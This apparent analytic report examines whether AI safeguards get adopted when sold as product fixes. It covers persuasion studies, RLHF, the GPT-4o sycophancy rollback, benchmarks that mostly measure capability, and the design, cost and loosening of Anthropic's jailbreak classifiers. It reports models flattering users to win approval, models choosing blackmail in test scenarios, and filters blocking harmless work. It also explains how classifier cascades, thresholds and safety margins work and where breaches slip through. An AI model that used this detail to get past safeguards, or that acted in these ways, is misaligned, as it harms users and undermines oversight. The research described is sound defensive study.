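The business case didn't increase people's commitment. It did no better than the responsibility argument even for investments that brought money and reputation, where it should have helped most. When an investment lost money and did nothing for the company's reputation, enthusiasm fell much further in the business-case group than in the other two. The researchers' explanation is that talk of profit crowds out people's own reasons for protecting the environment, so they consider only the finances.

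The strong safeguard in the earlier worked example is this kind of investment. If the INSEAD result carries over, a team that justified fraud monitoring by its savings could find it harder to get approval for weapons monitoring a year later, because the team has taught managers to judge monitoring by its savings. The pitch itself would cause this narrowing, even if the two kinds of monitoring never competed for staff.

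However, a study of 210 people spending imaginary money is limited evidence for that conclusion. An even split would put only 70 in each group, and participants answered the questionnaire straight after the videos, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts a week. The subtitle of the underlying journal article, *How to Encourage Business Professionals to Adopt Sustainable Practices*, says only that the business case "can backfire", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

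The results also support the responsibility argument less than INSEAD Knowledge's article implies. People who heard it rated businesses as harder to engage in sustainability than the other groups did, and the article reports no measure on which they did better than people who heard neither argument. The researchers recommend using both arguments together and being open about the trade-offs. That may be good advice, but no group in their experiment heard both.

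### Firms that actually signed up

Most of these studies measure what people say they would do. NRP 73's *Not Only for the Money* (2023), from a Swiss national research programme on the sustainable economy, reports how 851 small and medium-sized firms responded to phone calls offering free environmental consulting. The calls took place in Lucerne and Zug between June 2018 and October 2019. The researchers randomly varied whether the script stressed saving money or helping the environment, and whether it described the benefit as something to gain or an opportunity to miss.

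Sign-up rates for the four scripts were between 9.8% and 12.5%. The environmental scripts did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the environmental pitch was "just as effective" as the financial one, which is somewhat stronger than their data support. About 425 firms heard each kind of benefit. With sign-up rates near 11%, the margin of error on the difference is roughly four percentage points either way, more than a third of the sign-up rate. The researchers also say that their scripts may have differed too subtly to have an effect.

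In a survey asking firms why they had adopted environmental measures, 84.3% of respondents named personal convictions, well ahead of cost savings. Some of that gap probably reflects who replies to such surveys and which motives people prefer to admit to. In one such survey, for example, only 565 of the 5,232 firms approached responded.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to corporate adoption, and business framing had no advantage in it. But the firms were agreeing to a short, free check-up, which is a much smaller burden than the alignment tax of a safety classifier. The owner of a small Swiss firm may also be freer to act on personal convictions than an executive who answers to outside investors.

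### What the pitch does to other listeners

A company's justification for a policy reaches people besides the managers who approve it. Georgeac and Rattan (2023), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, studied the people companies hope to attract with diversity policies. They used an algorithm to classify how Fortune 500 companies justify diversity, and found that claims about performance were far more common than claims about fairness. They also ran five experiments with 151 to 1,019 participants each. LGBTQ+ professionals who read a business case expected to feel less at home in the company than those who read a fairness case, and were less attracted to it as a result. Women seeking jobs in science and engineering reacted similarly, while men did not. Among African American students, the business case also did worse than no justification.

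Georgeac and Rattan attribute the effect to social identity threat, the worry that others will judge you as a member of your group. This threat may affect performance as well as feelings. According to *The problem with how we talk about diversity*, from Smith School of Business, women who read one paragraph of a business case before a mock job interview did significantly worse in the interview. The school also reports that, for African Americans, the business case was about two to three times as damaging as the fairness case, which implies that the fairness case did some damage too.

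Other research on diversity is more favourable to such talk. *Happy Talk*, a study of how leaders justify diversity initiatives, cites earlier findings that rhetoric about the value of diversity increased employees' support for the initiatives and reduced discrimination. Both sets of findings can be true, because existing staff may welcome a justification that puts off the recruits it describes.

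Little of this transfers to AI safety. A company that hires a researcher to test models for bioweapon knowledge isn't valuing them for their group identity, so the mechanism Georgeac and Rattan identified is missing. More plausibly, people who joined a company to prevent catastrophes might lose interest in the work, or leave, if managers kept describing it as a sales feature. A company could test this cheaply by varying its job adverts and counting who applies.

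### Side benefits and public support

Climate campaigners have tried a pitch similar to the product-fix pitch on the public. They argue that cutting emissions creates green jobs, improves health or brings communities together, instead of arguing that it reduces the dangers of warming. They hope these benefits will feel more personal.

Bain and colleagues (2016) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries and found that those who expected action on climate change to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more motivated to act. This link was about as strong as the link between motivation and believing climate change is important, and it also held among people who doubted climate change was real.

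Bernauer and McGrath (2016) reached the opposite conclusion in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, based on two survey experiments with about 1,670 Americans. They tested messages about prosperity, community spirit and health against messages about reducing climate risk and found no significant differences in support, Climate Home News reported. They advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification.

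The two teams measured different things. Bain and colleagues asked what people already believed, and people who like climate policy for other reasons will tend to expect good things from it. That would produce the link they found even if the side benefits persuaded nobody. Bernauer and McGrath controlled what people read, so they could isolate the effect of the message, but a short message about green jobs may not convince anyone that the jobs will come. Side benefits might therefore motivate people who believe in them, even if mentioning them in a campaign has no effect.

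If the two kinds of message do equally well, as the Bernauer and McGrath result suggests, advocates of AI safeguards neither gain nor lose support by pitching a safeguard as a product fix. They therefore have to judge the pitch by its later effects on what a company builds and keeps.

### Which AI harms move people to act

Experiments on AI have found bigger differences between messages, but they mostly compare one harm with another rather than two reasons for adopting the same safeguard.

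Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran the most substantial of these experiments in March 2026. In a preregistered trial, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored highest at 100, followed by job losses at 58, damage to human relationships at 38, and human extinction at 14. These scores rank the harms and aren't percentages of people. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some actual behaviour, though signing a petition takes very little effort. The group's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had listed the danger that messages which work in controlled settings would fail to mobilise anyone outside them.

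An earlier message test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), also found that existential risk motivated people least but, unlike the other study, found that jobs and children motivated them most. What motivates people most may depend on the country, the wording and the week's news. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also concludes that talking about concrete harms "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". A message test can't establish that, because it doesn't measure what legislatures do.

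Extinction might also have scored low because it is abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports another experiment, in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The story was hypothetical and set in the future, but it did better than real cases from the news. So campaigners may not have to choose a present harm if they can describe a future one through a particular person. Hoes and Gilardi also found, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate problems.

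Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes American focus groups in which participants used dials to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. Messages that opened with current problems worked across the political spectrum. Participants also supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds more widely, people don't need to fear catastrophe to back safeguards against it. But focus groups are small, and these participants were judging rules that somebody else would have to pay for.

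The harm people care about affects what they ask for. Voters who are angry about a data centre's water use will want limits on data centres, and a company can satisfy them completely without improving its jailbreak defences. The same goes for job losses, which none of the four main safeguards prevents. Present harms help to sell a safeguard only if the safeguard would fix them, and the main safeguards wouldn't fix most of the harms at the top of Social Change Lab's index. Fraud, leaked data and abusive chatbots fit the safeguards much better, so campaigners who want public support for audits or monitoring would do well to test messages about those harms.

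### From these experiments to AI companies

None of these experiments tested a pitch on executives at an AI developer. The public can influence such companies by voting, suing or switching products, but signing a petition doesn't directly get a company to install a safeguard. The studies of managers are more relevant, and they suggest that an argument's success depends partly on the company. Rice Business, explaining the research by Mayer and colleagues, advises employees to listen to what their company says about its values and echo it. Applying this to AI companies is a guess, since the studies cover other industries. At Anthropic, an engineer can present protection against bioweapons as part of the mission. The same argument may sound irrelevant at a company that mainly talks about speed or usefulness, where a business case could work better.

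A useful experiment would offer everyone the same package of safeguards, varying only the argument for it, and then ask them to cut the budget. Researchers would record whether people who had heard the business case were more likely to drop the parts that protect only outsiders. Detecting a fall in approval for those parts from 50% to 40% would take about 385 people per argument, on the usual statistical assumptions. Far fewer people decide on safeguards at the leading developers, so researchers would probably have to recruit middle managers, or staff at companies that buy AI.

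## Does training that improves products also lower catastrophic risk?

Training that improves products makes models more accurate and easier to direct, but the evidence that it also lowers catastrophic risk is weak. The oldest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers developed it partly because they feared AI would pursue the wrong objectives. Five years later, it helped turn a language model into one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history.

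### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks, such as scrambling an egg, are easy to judge but hard to specify. A robot trained on a simple scoring rule may score well without doing what anyone wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this difficulty to worries about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values.

Their method learns the scoring rule from people. The system acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of clip that people pick. The system then trains to get high scores from the reward model, while people keep comparing clips of its latest behaviour. The reward model turns the scores of two clips, r(A) and r(B), into a prediction:

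P(person prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 73%. If the person picks B, training narrows the gap between the scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, although nobody had written a scoring rule for backflips.

The system is learning to produce outputs that a reward model predicts people will approve of, which can go wrong if people approve of the wrong thing or the reward model predicts badly. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story about an over-trained OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment. The model ended up treating wedding parties as the most positive subject and described one whatever the prompt.

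### From alignment research to ChatGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and these rankings were used to train the reward model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

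The paper presents this work as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions, but it also makes a business case. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used in GPT-3's original training, and raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

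The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones. Without that request it did no better, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause real harm. They left refusal training for later work.

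Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who instructed them and, through the choice of prompts, OpenAI's customers. They warned that a customer might want a model that keeps users on a platform for as long as possible, which the users may not want. Outsiders who might suffer from misuse had no part in the ratings.

OpenAI (2022) used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slight changes to how it collected the data. This time it also tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, though it warned that ChatGPT would sometimes comply with harmful ones. It credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs from its models. So the commercial version did include some protection against misuse. Training also passed on the raters' preferences. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers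 who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive.

### Did alignment research speed up commercial AI?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended this research in a 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Before 2017, he wrote, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in the harder problems that would remain even if it worked. These include the difficulty of evaluating the consequences of what an advanced system does, and the possibility that a system might behave well only until it is too powerful to correct. Christiano saw RLHF as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could work on these problems, and as a component of more ambitious methods in which AI helps people to judge AI.

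Critics said that RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more profitable. Christiano replied that RLHF had little effect on revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

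The InstructGPT results count against his claim about imitation. Raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a baseline trained only on example answers. That is a wide margin, but it doesn't show how many more customers would have paid.

One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, mostly thanks to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the easy chat interface and to progress in the underlying models that the public hadn't yet noticed. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The commenter thought the added investment would speed up advanced AI several times more than ordinary AI investment does. Neither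 had data that could isolate the effect of RLHF. The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of how badly a product does without RLHF, but this relied on another forum member's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

Another commenter argued that if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers who developed it achieved nothing, and if not, they are responsible for the commercial boost. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters. But a researcher who claims credit for two extra years of safer models also has to accept responsibility for the faster sales in that time.

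Critics also feared that RLHF would hide misalignment. Raters can only penalise behaviour that looks bad to them, so the training may leave bad behaviour that looks fine. Christiano accepted that such behaviour exists, but argued that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise cover up the same faults with cruder fixes. His reply works for researchers who look for hidden faults, but a company deciding whether to release a model may have only the ratings and a few tests to rely on.

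### An update that users liked

OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

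The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory of users, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish measurements of how much each change contributed.

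Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those doubts against the good test results and launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

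The multitask model predicts roughly this. Thumbs-up counts and trial results are easier to measure than an expert's unease, and OpenAI gave them more weight. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm from malicious users. OpenAI had used tests for hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block launches.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. Deception matters for loss of control as well as customer satisfaction, so an embarrassing product problem led the company to promise a stronger safeguard against catastrophe. This is some of the better evidence for selling safeguards as product fixes, though a promise doesn't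 show how the company handled later launches.

Other parts of OpenAI's response were aimed more at satisfying users. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, the company blamed a focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It also planned to let users choose among several personalities. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better signal than a thumbs-up, but a model that concealed its aims while serving people well would score highly on both.

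### Separating safety from capability

Developers often cite benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule, as evidence that a model has become safer. Regulators rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, notes that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in assessing high-risk systems. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, a company can report progress on safety just by training a larger model.

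*Safetywashing* tested how often that happens, using models that are now well out of date. Its researchers gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results that best captures the differences between models. Each model's capability score is its value on that sum:

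capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's standardised result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The table shows the calculation for five of the models. The capability scores are real, but the safety results are invented.

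| Model | Capability score (rank) | Truthful answers (rank) | Jailbreaks resisted (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 (1) | 60% (2) | 35% (4) |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (2) | 65% (1) | 50% (3) |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (3) | 48% (3) | 60% (2) |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (4) | 40% (5) | 80% (1) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (5) | 42% (4) | 30% (5) |

For n models without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6D/[n(n² − 1)], where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For truthfulness the differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so D is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. For jailbreaks they are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0, so D is 20 and the correlation is zero. In this example, a buyer who knew only the capability ranking could guess the truthfulness ranking quite well, but not the jailbreak ranking.

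The real results varied as widely. *Safetywashing* counts correlations below 40% as low and gives 67.5% as the average correlation between two capability tests. For all scores, higher means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Conversation quality, scored to match human preferences (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
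| Bias in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

The researchers concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and to the computing used in training. These included human preference, which RLHF optimises. A year before the GPT-4o update, they also found that sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. The weapons result is nearly true by definition, because a model that knows more biology will answer more questions about dangerous biology. It shows that the potential for misuse grows with capability, but not whether a model would refuse to help.

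*Safetywashing* also found that a benchmark's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it measures. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions in which the text supplies the answer and another in which it doesn't. Results on the first set had a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators meant these results only as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety.

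### What later studies found

The BBQ finding has held up. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. These companies may be presenting a reasoning score to customers as a measure of fairness.

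Later work casts doubt on the idea that safety is a single quantity. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found three separate abilities behind the results. A model's strictness in refusing requests barely predicted its truthfulness. Stricter models also wrongly refused more harmless requests in one test, so a developer can raise its refusal scores by accepting more of these errors.

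Among newer models too, the more capable ones aren't reliably safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol, the most capable model in that test, was barely safer than Kimi-K2.6, which scored more than a point lower on capability.

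Some evidence does suggest that more capable models are safer. *LPS-Bench* (2026) gave models long computer tasks and found that those better at following instructions generally completed the tasks more safely, though capability alone wasn't enough. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that safety improved with size in two model families, up to a point. A very large Qwen model did worse because it often treated malicious requests as if they had a legitimate purpose.

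Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether recorded actions by AI agents were unsafe. Models' usual R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless recordings they correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a usual score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

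Wang and colleagues also showed that results from small groups of models can be unstable. Among the first seven models they tested, those better at recognising harmless recordings tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. *Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, several from the same families, so its very high and very low correlations are more trustworthy than those near its 40% cut-off.

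The test closest to loss of control put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse (correlation −0.44) but do better at ordinary customer-service tasks. The models that were better at customer service were therefore, on average, more inclined to blackmail. This result is a warning, but the sample is small, and Wang and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

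### Safety that comes with capability

A safety property still matters if it improves with capability. A hospital needs a truthful model whether the truthfulness came from a special project or a larger training run. A high correlation with capability suggests only that the property needs no special effort. By that standard, preventing jailbreaks and sycophancy takes more effort than making a model truthful.

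Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the correlation may partly reflect deliberate safety training. Developers with the money to train the most capable models can also afford more safety training, and *LPS-Bench* names safety tuning as a likely reason why companies' closed models did well. If those companies cut the safety training, the correlation could disappear. Safety training is probably not the main explanation for the correlation between capability and truthfulness, since *Safetywashing* found a correlation of 69.7% among base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots.

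A better benchmark score also doesn't mean that overall risk has fallen. A more capable model may give fewer wrong answers about medicine but also contain more information about making a pathogen. Customers will reward better medical answers, but protecting people from the added pathogen risk takes separate work.

Developers can find out what a training method contributes by testing versions of the same model trained with and without it for both usefulness and harm, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT.

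## How were jailbreak defences justified, and what was relaxed?

Anthropic justified its main jailbreak defences by the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It considered customers' interests mostly when limiting how burdensome the defences could be. When the company loosened them in 2026, it mainly stopped blocking harmless questions, but in cybersecurity it also began to allow work it had deliberately blocked before. It published little evidence of what the looser versions fail to block.

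### Filters built to stop weapons

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design behind Anthropic's later filters. The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. They were concerned about people without scientific training, who would need specific instructions rather than general knowledge for each of the many steps in making a weapon, and who couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. An occasional answer wouldn't get such a person far, but a universal jailbreak might. The team did the work to meet commitments in Anthropic's frontier safety policy, and their statement of the problem doesn't mention leaked secrets or offensive answers.

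The classifiers are trained using a constitution, a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibits help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers use software to translate, rephrase and disguise these examples so that they resemble what attackers send, and train two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it. After each token (a word or part of one), the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also interrupts more innocent users.

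The paper discusses customers as part of making the defence practical. Sharma and colleagues wanted it to use a reasonable amount of computing, let answers appear as the model writes them, and produce few enough false positives to avoid frustrating legitimate users. Their finished version added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

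The paper's best-known result comes from a test of an early prototype, which refused far more requests than the finished version. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten weapons questions, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The finished version might have held out as well, but these attackers never tested it.

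### Cutting the cost

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the extra computing and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the original system. Testers had also found ways past it. The team's first remedy was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It roughly halved the rate of serious breaches but took 50% more computing to run.

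They then saved money by checking most traffic less carefully. In their two-stage system, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes about a tenth of it to a better classifier that costs three times as much. That works out at about 43% of the cost of giving everything to the better one (a third plus a tenth). In the final version, a linear probe replaces the cheap classifier. A probe is a simple detector that reads the main model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway, so it costs almost nothing. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and for those requests the system combines two scores:

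final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe scores an answer at 2, the classifier scores it at −1, and the threshold is 1. The combined score is 0.65, so the answer continues, although the probe alone would have stopped it. Averaging helps because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
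|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute the older defence used, not of the compute the model uses. If the older defence still added 23.7% to the model's compute, the new one would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, because the older design in this comparison isn't identical to the one from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues advertise a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the most compute-intensive system in the table, but the reduction relative to the older design is about 29-fold.

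In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of requests. That is about a third lower than their own figure for the older design, 0.073%. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a sevenfold drop and makes the improvement look larger than it is. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-classifier version, though one request in 2,000 is still very few.

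Testers found one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. One breach is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the final system were no better than the older one, we would expect 3.7 breaches, and there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also disclosed that experts working outside the reward programme had found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system. The final version is probably stronger than its predecessors, but how much stronger is uncertain.

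The test questions in both papers concerned weapons, so by January 2026 the safeguard had not narrowed to customers' complaints. The researchers hadn't found anyone to pay for it, but they had made it more attractive to businesses by reducing the alignment tax. It added around 1% to computing costs, which is low enough that businesses need little persuasion to adopt it.

### A filter that makes a product possible

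Anthropic's Mythos-class models gave the classifiers a business case that neither paper had made. The company held back the first of these models in April 2026, then released a successor in two forms on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and everyone else could buy Fable 5, the same model with a set of classifiers added. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. In Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

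Those sessions can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests in January, because one session may contain many requests. But the filters had become much broader. Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, whereas Fable 5 blocked almost all biology at launch.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a document about their abilities and risks, used an experiment to explain the company's concern. Six biologists, three generalists and three specialists, were each paired with an expert in using AI to design a strategy against an engineered crop disease. Two of the generalists' teams outperformed all three specialists' teams, which suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its policy's threshold for help with novel weapons, but it added the broader filters anyway.

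It also had a strong commercial reason to do so. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative to a very broad filter was to hold the model back for weeks or months. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the filter's earnings were all the sales Fable 5 made in that time. This helps explain why Anthropic accepted so many more false positives than its researchers had aimed for. The same commercial deadline led Anthropic to move staff from other teams and double the number of researchers and engineers on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. The multitask model predicts that commercial work will draw staff away from catastrophic-risk work, but here commercial pressure added staff to it.

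This business case depends on someone refusing to release the model without a filter, and at launch Anthropic itself refused. A company with no such policy, and no government watching, could have earned more by selling the unfiltered model, because customers disliked the filters. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Another security veteran complained that just asking for secure code triggered the filter.

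### The export controls

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the situation a fragile truce. OpenAI was also under pressure. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reported that the company had been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

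*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the Amazon report revealed no special danger, because every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and admitted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. By its own account, Anthropic made the product worse for customers to prevent something that was not very dangerous. It said it had worked closely with the government on the classifier, but didn't say whether the government had required it. Its most likely motive was to get the model back on sale.

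The 99% figure covers one technique. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, because the filter detects the request and reroutes it without changing what the model can do. A different technique might get past the filter. Anthropic reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's summary of their opinion and came without test results.

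### False positives and protection

The largest relaxation came on 7 August, when Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users had complained since the launch. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that over-blocking had become a running joke and that some sessions had stopped partway through a task. After the change, users could get help with lab results, symptoms and textbook biology much more often. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

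Fewer fallbacks could mean that a filter has become more accurate or just more permissive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the launch filter stopped 10,000 biology requests a day, including every dangerous one.

| | At launch | More accurate filter | More permissive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests stopped | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 9,950 | 1,450 | 1,470 |
| Dangerous requests stopped | 50 | 50 | 30 |
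| Dangerous requests missed | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Both new filters cut fallbacks by 85%, but only the more accurate one still catches every dangerous request. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications. It didn't say how often the classifier misses either. It could have tested the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous requests, including disguised ones, and published both miss rates.

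There are still reasons to think the August change mostly removed false positives. Anthropic rewrote the constitution with outside experts' advice and retrained the classifier, which can improve accuracy, unlike just raising the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues had shown that a better design can reduce both breaches and refusals. Most of the questions the classifier now allows, such as requests for help with a cholesterol test, would also be of little use to someone building a weapon.

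Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that it considers probably harmless, and it calls this band a safety margin. If a jailbreak gets slightly past the filter, the attacker usually reaches only material in this band. Narrowing the margin therefore reduces false positives but makes small breaches more serious, even if the classifier still recognises every undisguised dangerous request.

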